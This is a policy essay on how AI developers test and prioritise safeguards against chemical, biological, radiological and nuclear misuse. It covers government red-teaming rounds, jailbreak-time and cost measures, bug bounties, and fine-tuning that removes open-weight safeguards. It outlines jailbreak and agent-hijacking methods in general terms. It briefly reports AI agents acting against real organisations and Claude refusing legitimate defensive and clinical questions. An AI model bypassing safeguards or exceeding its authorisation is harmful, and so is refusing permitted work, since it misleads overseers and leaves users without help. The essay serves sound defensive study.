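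OpenAI ranks nuclear research ahead of radiological research by severity. That would be a fair way to divide a budget if both were equally easy to do, but nuclear work has to wait for clearances, secure rooms and an agency with time to help. A company could begin much of the radiological work immediately with hospital physicists, radiation-safety officers and the regulators who license radioactive sources. Together they could write the rules, and thousands of harmless questions from medicine and industry, without seeing classified documents. Work on the security of particular sites would still need government help.

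A radiological safeguard would probably prevent fewer expected deaths than an equally effective nuclear one. But it could be ready sooner, and it would cover attacks that face weaker physical barriers. A developer waiting for a government partner on nuclear weapons has little reason to delay radiological safeguards.

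## Testing safeguards in rounds with outside evaluators

The NNSA helped Anthropic improve its nuclear classifier by checking the labels, then checking again after Anthropic revised the classifier. Outside evaluators test biological safeguards in a similar cycle, but they do it by trying to break the safeguards. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do much of this work.

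The fullest descriptions are Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). NIST (2025), the US standards agency that includes CAISI, and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* both confirmed the work but referred readers to the companies for details. Most of what the public knows about the faults found in testing therefore comes from the companies whose products had them. Each company chose which faults to describe, though both accounts are fairly frank.

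### The steps of a round

1. Agree the scope. The developer and the evaluator decide which systems to test, for which kinds of misuse, and what counts as getting past the safeguards. UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, as OpenAI's own policies define it.
2. Grant access. The developer supplies the system and, ideally, the documents that explain how its safeguards work.
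3. Test. The evaluator attacks the safeguards by hand and with automated tools.
4. Report. The evaluator describes each fault in enough detail for the developer's engineers to reproduce it. UK AISI's work with OpenAI produced more than a dozen such reports.
5. Repair. Anthropic expects that it can often adjust a classifier within one to ten days, but that an attack exposing a deeper weakness may take weeks or months to fix.
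6. Retest. The evaluator attacks the repaired system, and the cycle starts again.

In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, says that companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". The report is useful, but only another attack can show whether the repair works, and a developer can easily leave out that last step.

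How much testers find in a round depends heavily on their access. Anthropic gave the government testers prototypes of its classifiers before release, along with several versions of its models, from completely unprotected to fully protected. Testers could develop an attack on a weakly protected version and then improve it against stronger ones. They could also compare the answers an attack produced with the unprotected model's full answers to measure how much detail was lost.

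Anthropic shared its safeguard designs, its list of known weaknesses and its detailed rules on prohibited requests with the testers. They could also see the classifiers' scores, which showed them how close an attack came to working, while an ordinary user learns only whether the system blocked a message.

OpenAI gave UK AISI similar access. It let the testers read the reasoning of its safety monitors and switch off individual safeguards to examine the others. It also stopped its systems from banning their accounts. OpenAI points out that real attackers, who have none of these advantages, would find some of the faults much harder to discover. That difference is a good reason to grant the access, because the developer can repair the faults testers find before attackers discover them.

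### Why testers need to come back

Suppose a safeguard has ten faults and a week of testing has a 30% chance of finding each one. A single week of testing before release would miss about seven. If the testers return for four more weeks and the developer repairs everything they find, fewer than two faults should remain (10 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 1.7). This hypothetical example overstates the benefit of repeated testing, since some faults are harder to find than others and repairs can introduce new ones. But a single test can't find faults that later repairs introduce.

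Testers also get better as they learn how a system works. In July 2025, CAISI found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT agent and at first thought attackers couldn't use them. After more analysis, it combined them with a way of hijacking the agent to produce an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The attack involved control of a user's computer, not weapons, but a tester with only a few days might have stopped after concluding that attackers couldn't use the weaknesses.

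Both companies kept in close contact with the testers. UK AISI and OpenAI met roughly every week from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, while Anthropic and its government partners spoke daily at critical times. In general terms, the published findings and repairs were these:

| Developer | Weakness | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Hidden instructions misled early classifiers | Patched the weakness |
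| Anthropic | A universal jailbreak disguised harmful exchanges | Restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack |
| Anthropic | Testers could disguise the wording of requests | Improved detection of disguised content |
| OpenAI | Universal jailbreaks got past the monitoring system | Strengthened the monitors and measured them against those jailbreaks |
| OpenAI | Some product settings let harmful content through without a check | Changed the settings |

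The restructuring is probably the best argument for testing in rounds with outside evaluators. Anthropic restructured its design instead of only blocking that one jailbreak, because the testers had shown that the design was vulnerable to a whole family of attacks. The faulty settings at OpenAI also show why evaluators should test the finished product, since a classifier can perform perfectly in a laboratory and still miss content that the product never sends to it.

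Anthropic's government testers found weaknesses both before and after release. They also built a system that automatically improves attacks and used it to turn a fairly weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

### Testing the model and testing its safeguards

Evaluators should turn a model's safeguards off to measure what it can do, and leave them on to test whether they work. A developer needs both results, because weak safeguards matter much more when the model has dangerous knowledge.

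UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) contains both kinds of test. In one test of ability, people without a science background wrote laboratory plans for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a workable plan were 4.7 times as high for those with AI models as for those with only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 34% of the AI group would have. The test did not measure how hard it would be to get the same help from a model with safeguards.

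In its safeguard tests, UK AISI measures how often a model complies with harmful requests. It warns that compliance may not indicate risk, since the answers could be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

Testing a model's ability while some of its safeguards are still active makes the results hard to interpret. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI had switched off the biological content filters, but the model still had its refusal training. On tasks involving specialised protein-design tools, it refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions about its ability.

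SecureBio did find, however, that the model sometimes declined a request, offered a safer alternative, and then gave information that partly answered the original question. A test that only counted refusals would have recorded these responses as successes. SecureBio didn't systematically try to jailbreak the model, so whether the safeguards would stop a highly motivated user remained uncertain.

### How long it takes an expert to get through

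UK AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. It compared the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The expert needed 10 minutes for the earlier system, using a weakness that was already public. The later system required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

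This is a large improvement, but the comparison covers only two systems in one of the best-defended fields. UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, and basic, widely available attacks still work on some recent systems.

The protection is also much weaker outside biology. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. UK AISI says companies often design extra monitoring for one kind of misuse, which leaves other kinds less protected. Some subjects are also easier to defend because they have fewer legitimate uses.

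Companies can extend the effort to other fields. According to The New York Times, Davies and his team recently took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, which is much closer to the times for biological misuse than to 10 minutes. The tests involved different systems and may not be comparable, but the result suggests that safeguards against hacking are no longer as weak as those for the other categories were.

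The experts needed seven hours, still less than a working day, and UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. By the end of the work with OpenAI, searching for a universal jailbreak also set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost the account before finding one. These times are therefore more useful for comparing safeguards than for predicting how long a terrorist would need.

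Expert hours may also become a less useful measure as attacks become automated. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With such a technique, an attack that once took an expert all day could need mostly computing time.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, measures the difficulty in dollars instead. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on more than three-quarters of harmful requests in a field. The cost was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

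These results are consistent with UK AISI's finding that it can break every system it has tested, because FAR.AI's main figures are for an attacker who makes little effort, and FAR.AI held some attacks back. For some models, expertise increased the number of successful jailbreaks about tenfold.

The ranking also suggests that naming a type of weapon in a company's written policy doesn't protect against its misuse. Google DeepMind and xAI, which made the two weaker models, name all four types in their policies, while Anthropic and OpenAI set thresholds for only two. UK AISI found that models' raw ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. It thinks the work a company puts into its defences matters most.

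### Bug bounties

Governments have few testers, so developers also pay members of the public to find faults. In May 2025, Anthropic offered $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of its weapons classifiers, with more for jailbreaks that worked on more questions and produced better answers.

Anthropic estimated that a skilled person might need 50 hours to find a good one. A tester who succeeded in that time would earn $520 an hour at the top payment. If only one skilled tester in ten succeeded within 50 hours, the average return would be $52 an hour. In the public challenge, only one person clearly succeeded, although many participants probably spent far less than 50 hours.

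The later top payment of $45,000 comes to $900 an hour, again assuming 50 hours of work. Others might also pay for jailbreaks, so Anthropic has said it might raise its rewards if jailbreaks prove to be worth more.

Anthropic also runs its monitoring classifiers on the bounty traffic, where it knows that people are trying to get past the safeguards, and measures how many of them the classifiers detect. It can't make the same measurement on ordinary traffic because nobody knows how many attackers that traffic contains.

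Bounties produce many reports from people with varied skills, while specialist teams are better at finding complicated faults, so neither replaces the other. A bounty also covers only the questions the developer chooses.

### Which weapons the outsiders test

Published outside testing covers the four categories very unevenly:

| Evaluator | Biological | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
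| UK AISI | Model ability and safeguards | Model ability | No results reported |
| CAISI | Model ability and safeguards | Model ability | No results reported |
| SecureBio | Model ability, with some checks of refusals | No results reported | No results reported |
| Anthropic's bug bounty, February 2026 | Safeguards | Not covered | Not covered |
| FAR.AI | Safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| NNSA | Not its field | Not its field | Model ability and Anthropic's nuclear classifier |

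OpenAI's approach raises the question of whether biology tests can stand in for chemistry tests, and UK AISI's chemistry results help answer it. UK AISI has more than 280 questions in each field. Models first outscored biology experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best models scored about 60% higher than the experts. In chemistry, models were catching up quickly.

So biology tests would have given a developer early warning about chemistry, at least by this measure. However, the questions cover general science and laboratory work, not weapons. The chemistry experts also set a higher standard, scoring 48% on their questions, while the biologists scored 38% on theirs.

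Outside experts influence the order of a developer's work long before they test anything. Anthropic developed the threat models for its 2025 safeguards with help from SecureBio and the consulting firm Deloitte. Both organisations and Signature Science helped create the long virology tasks Anthropic uses to judge its models. SecureBio also helped make the virology troubleshooting test on which Mythos 5 far outscored human experts.

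Biosecurity experts are sensible partners for a company worried about pandemics, but the tests they write are about biology. The developer then builds safeguards against the biological dangers those tests reveal, and other biosecurity experts attack those safeguards. Meanwhile, nobody reports faults in the radiological safeguards, and managers could easily take the lack of reports as a sign that those safeguards work.

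The system cards show this pattern. In Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, the sections on chemical risks, radiological and nuclear risks, and biological risks all begin on the same page, but the biological section runs for at least nine more pages and includes expert red-teaming and a session with CAISI. For Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic did no dedicated red-teaming on chemical weapons but kept classifiers that block high-priority chemical weapons content with no legitimate use. This description of the classifiers is the clearest public description of how narrow Anthropic's chemical coverage is.

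A developer that wants to extend its safeguards should therefore hire outside testers before building the new ones. Industrial chemists or radiation-safety officers could help write the threat model and then attack the finished safeguard. If the developer hires them only after the safeguard is ready, it may find that it has built the wrong one.

### The limits of testing by invitation

CAISI and UK AISI test these companies' unreleased systems under voluntary agreements. The first US agreements were with Anthropic and OpenAI, and more companies have since joined. UK AISI expanded its research partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began one with Microsoft in May 2026 that includes safeguard testing. Because the agreements are voluntary, a company can offer less access in the next round, and companies with weak safeguards have the most reason to do so.

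Developers also influence the scope of testing. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic ran only automated tests of chemical and biological risk because it judged the model less capable overall than Mythos 5. UK AISI tested Opus 5, but for hacking ability and alignment.

Anthropic's judgment may well be right, but it was not obvious from the scores. Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on the virology troubleshooting test (0.59 against 0.56) and matched or beat it on several others. Anthropic gave weight to a small protein-design experiment in which Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, while one run of an early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 and another delivered none. With so few runs, an outside opinion would have been valuable.

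Outside evaluators often have little time as well. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for eight days, and three experts spent a total of about 22 hours in open-ended conversations with it. Each expert therefore had about seven hours, roughly what UK AISI's expert needed to break a single well-defended system. By comparison, OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns for its 2025 biological safeguards. SecureBio's experts were also testing early versions of GPT-5.5, which may have differed from the one customers received.

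Readers see only part of the result. Anthropic redacted its 2025 safeguards report and kept the details of its threat models internal. UK AISI doesn't name the two systems in its comparison of 10 minutes and seven hours. The New York Times agreed to withhold the name of a system that had given testers a recipe for a lethal mixture. Publishing the method would be reckless, but customers and regulators would learn a lot from the name alone.

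Outside evaluators seem to face a trade-off between access and openness. The government institutes see prototypes and internal documents but usually publish figures without naming the models, whereas FAR.AI names the models and gives a price for each. The public needs both approaches, because a public ranking puts more pressure on careless companies and private testing gives more help to willing ones.

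OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* suggests that a published evaluation should disclose the system and tools tested, the methods and resources used, and the checks on the results. An evaluator could disclose all of this without describing a successful attack. The evaluator should also report which weapon categories a safeguard test covered and whether anyone retested the safeguards after they were repaired.

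Developers have some good reasons to limit access, because evaluators can have accidents too. In 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute has since changed its security. An evaluator that holds an unprotected model needs security comparable to the developer's own, and a small group of chemists or hospital physicists may not be able to afford it. They could work on the developer's premises instead, but they would then depend more on the company.

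### Outside reviews, embedded evaluators and audits

Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. This is a small improvement on letting management choose a reviewer alone, but the trust doesn't have to request a review, and a reviewer who only reads a report may learn little about whether the safeguards work.

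But a reviewer can find problems that red-teamers miss. CAISI and UK AISI could have attacked Anthropic's biological classifiers for years without learning that the classifiers weren't running on its contractors' platforms. A reviewer who asked for a list of every access route, with evidence that the classifiers were running on each, might have found the gap quickly.

Another remedy proposed in 2026 is to embed evaluators inside the company throughout development. They could watch a safeguard change from week to week, question the engineers and notice when a category had no tests. They would also avoid the rush before a release.

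Embedded evaluators may come to see problems as their hosts do, or confidentiality rules may stop them from telling anyone else. They should therefore answer to an outside employer and have the right to publish a conclusion, even if the company can remove dangerous details. One generalist also couldn't judge safeguards for four kinds of weapon, so an evaluator would need a budget to bring in specialists.

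Companies could still withdraw either arrangement, which is the main argument for audits required by law. OpenAI wants the US government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger CAISI, arguing that no state can fully match the federal government's expertise, resources and access. It also supports mandatory national safety requirements. OpenAI has an interest in a single national system, which would be simpler to follow than many state laws, but its point about expertise is good. A federal body is also better placed than a private auditor to bring in people with nuclear clearances.

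Required audits would create a lot of work for the few people qualified to do them. If ten developers each release three major models a year and each model needs a six-week round from a team of four, testing would take 720 person-weeks a year, or about 16 full-time specialists working 45 weeks each. That is feasible for one weapon category. Covering all four would take more than 60 specialists, including chemists and people with nuclear clearances who already have other jobs.

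A law could reduce the burden by concentrating full rounds on new safeguards and large jumps in ability, with shorter retests for minor releases. It should also let the auditor choose part of the scope. Otherwise, a developer could meet the requirement every year by thoroughly testing only its biological classifier.

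## Setting an order with a small team or open weights

A small developer can choose from the same safeguards as OpenAI or Anthropic but has far fewer people to build them. If it also releases its model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without classifiers, monitoring or access checks.

### What a small developer lacks

Small developers seem to have published little about how they handle weapons risks. Magic, a coding start-up, is an exception, though its 2024 policy covered biological weapons and not chemical, radiological or nuclear ones. Magic planned to start full tests for dangerous abilities once its models passed a set score on a public coding benchmark. Checking that trigger costs almost nothing, but a coding score is weak evidence of what a model can do in biology. Most other evidence about the constraints on small developers is indirect and comes from what larger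 organisations have needed to do the same work.

Specialist knowledge is expensive, and a company of thirty might employ one biologist and no chemists. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a cost of more than $200,000 for the WMDP tests and the training documents that go with them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for a single test of laboratory troubleshooting, OpenAI had biologists with PhDs write up more than 100 procedures they had carried out themselves. OpenAI kept 52 of these and had 12 experts take the test to set a human baseline.

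Nuclear work also requires security clearances or an agency willing to help, and a start-up would compete with every larger developer for the NNSA's few specialists.

Governments have built their closest partnerships with the biggest companies. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, and Google DeepMind will work closely with it. Smaller firms may still get help from the lab, but they can't afford to buy influence over it.

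Anthropic's latest classifier design adds only an estimated 1% to a model's running costs, so computing cost is probably less of an obstacle than it seems. Writing the rules and training the classifier is harder for a small team, because that work takes about as long for a thousand users as for a hundred million.

A small company also has little traffic to learn from. Suppose one conversation in a million is a serious attempt at misuse. A service with 100 million conversations a day would get 100 attempts daily, while one with 20,000 would get one about every 50 days. The small company would have to rely on synthetic attacks and other people's reports. It could still measure false positives fairly quickly. If 1% of its conversations were about biology, it would collect 3,000 such conversations in 15 days.

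### Why open weights are a separate problem

Large companies also release open-weight models, and their size doesn't help them control what happens to those models after release. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra describes tests in which her team found it trivial and cheap to remove the safeguards from several capable open-weight models. She adds that getting information out of a model is only one small step towards an attack.

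An open-weight developer also can't repair its mistakes. It can publish a better version, but it can't recall the copies people already have.

A hosted model can look much safer than its weights are. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of OpenAI's model with its biological classifiers switched off. That version rarely refused on one test of requests it should refuse, while every version with full safeguards always refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. If OpenAI had released the early version's weights, the downloaded model would rarely have refused the test requests, even if nobody had modified it.

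### Filtering the training data

Data filtering is the natural place for an open-weight developer to start, because the gaps it leaves in a model's knowledge remain after someone downloads the model. O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtering works by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered data and the others on data from which they had removed biology text that could be relevant to weapons.

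Their filter had two stages. The first searched the training data for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific documents. About 92% of the documents in the main training set passed this check. In the second stage, a small classifier selected which of the rest to remove. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the search had flagged.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. At $4 per chip-hour, that would cost about $11,500, which a small team could afford.

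Someone who always picked the longest answer on the biology part of WMDP would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, on which the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

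The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand.

O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, as a business might fine-tune a model on its own documents. This harmless training quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, but had no effect on the filtered models. Customers could therefore disable some safeguards by accident, but probably not filtering.

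Filtering failed when the researchers gave the model a passage containing the answer. A model can use information it was never trained on if that information is in its prompt, and agents can search the web for it. Circuit breaking helped here, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unsolved problem. Someone who can find the right passage has already done part of the work, which makes the failure less serious, but a capable model can still explain the passage or combine it with others.

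The experiment covered only biology, measured textbook-style knowledge, and used small models that had not been trained as chatbots. The method should work for chemistry with a new list of terms.

### How cheaply someone can undo a filter

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps would cost less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues had already acknowledged that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands. They expect the bottleneck to be good training material, which someone has to find or write. Nobody has measured how hard that would be for truly dangerous material.

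Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on protein language models, which learn patterns in proteins. Developers usually release these models with open weights. The researchers trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

As models grow, they get better at predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. The filtered models gained only 36% as much from growing as the unfiltered ones did on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. So the filter was selective, and it had a bigger effect on larger models. But most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and some families showed almost none, which can't be seen from an average score.

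Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this took only 12 to 20 hours on one H100 and cost $47 to $79. The earlier *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) also found that fine-tuning could quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights. These results don't support that argument for a model that would be dangerous without filtering. Filtering is still worthwhile because it takes few resources and stops novices who lack the skill or data to reverse it.

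### Testing the worst case before release

OpenAI took a different approach in August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as a skilled attacker could, then measured the result. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars who could not build such a model from scratch.

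They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. Then they trained it to use a web browser and to solve biology problems, including finding errors that another model had inserted into laboratory procedures.

The modified model scored below OpenAI's o3 on three of the company's four biology tests and one point above it on the fourth. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High level. On four more tests from SecureBio, the modified model performed about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. The modified model was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach High for biological and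 chemical risk.

OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training. This had no visible effect, as the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without that cut. The result is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can still learn a fact that appears in half as many documents, and a developer that wants to prevent this has to remove nearly all of them.

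Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models in the same way, so their comparison probably erred on the side of caution by overstating how much gpt-oss added. But all eight tests were about biology, which is a bigger weakness for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. If gpt-oss had turned out to be unusually good at chemistry, OpenAI could not have added a chemical classifier after releasing it.

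Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging each release only by how much risk it adds. Suppose 100 people seek help with a weapon and the best open model enables 10 of them to succeed. A new model enables 12. After five releases with increases of that size, 20 succeed, yet every developer could truthfully say its model had added little. A developer therefore needs an absolute limit as well as a comparison with its rivals.

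*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports the same kind of testing, on the grounds that a worst-case assessment of open weights has to include malicious fine-tuning.

### What evaluators find in current open-weight models

Open-weight models have improved greatly since gpt-oss. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with general ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. OpenAI had begun treating products as High for biology five months before it released GPT-5.2, so an open-weight model may well have reached that level too. CAISI's general score doesn't show whether one has, because it didn't measure help with weapons.

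GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI tested the American models as customers use them, with their classifiers running, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without classifiers, so some of the gap comes from hosting rather than from how Z.ai trained the model. CAISI measured whether the models answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

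The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a worse result from the safety non-profit SaferAI. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses. The two sets of tasks probably differ in how openly they signal bad intent, so both results could be right.

Kimi K3, another Chinese model, came out in July. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that a joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI found the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. The assessment focused on hacking, so a developer can learn little from it about the model's biological or chemical safeguards.

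One advantage of open weights, as these evaluations show, is that a government can test the model without the developer's cooperation. But a test done after release can't keep a dangerous model off people's computers.

### Which companies the laws leave out

California's law covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliated companies, must publish and follow a framework. The others must still publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. New York's law, as amended, uses the same two thresholds.

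The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also add models below that limit. The Code's safety chapter is for models with systemic risk. Releasing the weights doesn't exempt such a model. The Code lets small and medium-sized companies comply in simpler ways, for example with less reporting, and they can ask the AI Office for help arranging outside evaluations.

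At the chip prices and efficiency that Maiwald and colleagues assumed, a training run at the American limit would cost about $330 million, and one at the European limit about $33 million. A team of thirty is unlikely to reach either.

Revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's models could be, though. Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025, far below the $500 million limit, and investors valued it at about $65 billion by July 2026. Its revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continued, it would not pass the limit until 2028, two years after it released what was probably the world's most capable open-weight model. (Whether an American state could enforce its law against a company in Beijing is another matter.)

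### Proportionality and the least protected model

There is a good case for asking less of small companies, because much of the cost of a safeguard is fixed. A $500,000 programme would be a negligible expense for OpenAI but could take several percent of a start-up's budget. If the rules required such programmes, some start-ups would close, and the large companies would face less competition.

Open weights also have defensive uses. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff turned to open-weight models to investigate because Claude's safeguards misclassified their work as an attack. The article also describes a July letter in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open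 weights.

But an attacker can move to whichever capable model is least protected, regardless of the developer's size. Legitimate users already switch models when a safeguard gets in their way. A researcher's blog post, bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about preparing clinical samples, while several open-weight models answered it. An expert graded the best of those answers higher than the one from Claude Opus 5. The researcher used the open models through an online service, and one good answer cost five cents. This was a single question with one grader, but it shows that a user doesn't need expensive hardware to switch.

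A small company's obligations should therefore depend mainly on how its model compares with what people can already get. If much better models are freely available, an attacker would have little reason to use the company's model, and an expensive classifier would prevent very little. Refusal training and basic tests would be enough. If its model would become the most capable one with weak safeguards, the company needs serious protection even if it has only thirty employees. Lawmakers could likewise add a capability test to the revenue and computing limits in their exemptions.

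Companies that host open models for others could also supply some of the missing safeguards by running one biological classifier in front of every model they offer. This would protect against users who can't run the models themselves, and thirty-person developers would not each have to build their own classifier.

### An order for a team of thirty

Suppose a company has thirty employees, spends $15 million a year and trains its own language model. It sets aside $550,000, or just under 4% of its spending, for CBRN safeguards. These figures are invented to illustrate how the priorities might differ between a hosted release and an open-weight one.

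| Work | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training for all four categories | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Public tests of knowledge and refusals | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Data filtering | $70,000 | $140,000 |
| Biological classifier and monitoring | $250,000 | $40,000, for a classifier that others can run |
| Worst-case fine-tuning | None | $200,000 |
| Shared tools and part-time specialists for the other categories | $75,000 | $35,000 |
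| Outside attacks or review | $80,000 | $60,000 |
| Total | $550,000 | $550,000 |

Refusal training is the first priority because it takes few resources and covers all four categories at once. A chemist, a biologist and a radiation-safety officer could each review the rules in a few days. The nuclear rules would have to stay general, but refusing plain requests for help with a bomb takes no secret knowledge.

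The company can then use other people's tests. With WMDP, it should correct for lucky guesses, as O'Brien and colleagues did. To test refusals, it can use SecureBio's BioTIER, a set of 542 expert-written prompts sorted into three levels of risk. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that SecureBio now runs the test regularly on models from ten developers, measuring how often each model refuses hazardous prompts and how often it answers harmless ones. A small team could therefore compare its model with those of much larger companies.

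FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a newer test for chemistry called DualChem, a set of 600 questions that Scale AI developed with the US government's CAISI (since renamed CAISSI). Across about 30 models, even those that recognised a question as having harmful uses answered it in most cases. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. This makes the results more trustworthy, but a small company would have to ask Scale or the government to run the test.

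If the model scores well below free alternatives, the company can postpone the more expensive work and save the money for its next model.

Data filtering is third in priority but has to be done first, before training begins. O'Brien and colleagues have published their filtering code, which the company could adapt. The hosted developer could filter only biology and add a chemical classifier later. The open-weight developer can't rely on adding a classifier after release, so it should filter chemistry too, which accounts for most of its higher figure in the table. A company that builds on someone else's open-weight model can't filter the original training data, so it should ask what the first developer removed.

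For a hosted model, a small company's largest expense is one good biological classifier and a person to review what it flags. The company could start with an ordinary language model that follows written instructions, then train its own classifier once it knows which mistakes matter. For chemical, radiological and nuclear misuse, it would rely on shared work where it can. Anthropic has offered to share its method for guarding against nuclear misuse with the industry, and several small companies could hire the same chemist to write shared rules.

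The open-weight developer would spend that money on worst-case fine-tuning. It can't match the attacker OpenAI imagined, so it should treat its result as the minimum an attacker could achieve and leave a wide margin below its limit. It should also test the filtered model with access to a search tool and relevant papers, since filters are weakest under those conditions. Publishing a classifier alongside the weights would help honest businesses that run the model, though an attacker would leave it out.

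With only half the money, the hosted developer could keep the first three lines of the table, which cost $145,000, and use the remaining $130,000 for a simple classifier and a short outside test. The open-weight developer would have $60,000 left after the same three lines, too little for a convincing worst-case test. If its model were close to the best open-weight models, it should host the model and wait to release the weights until it could afford the test or clearly stronger models were free to download. During a few months of hosting, the company would also learn how people use and misuse the model while it could still fix the problems.
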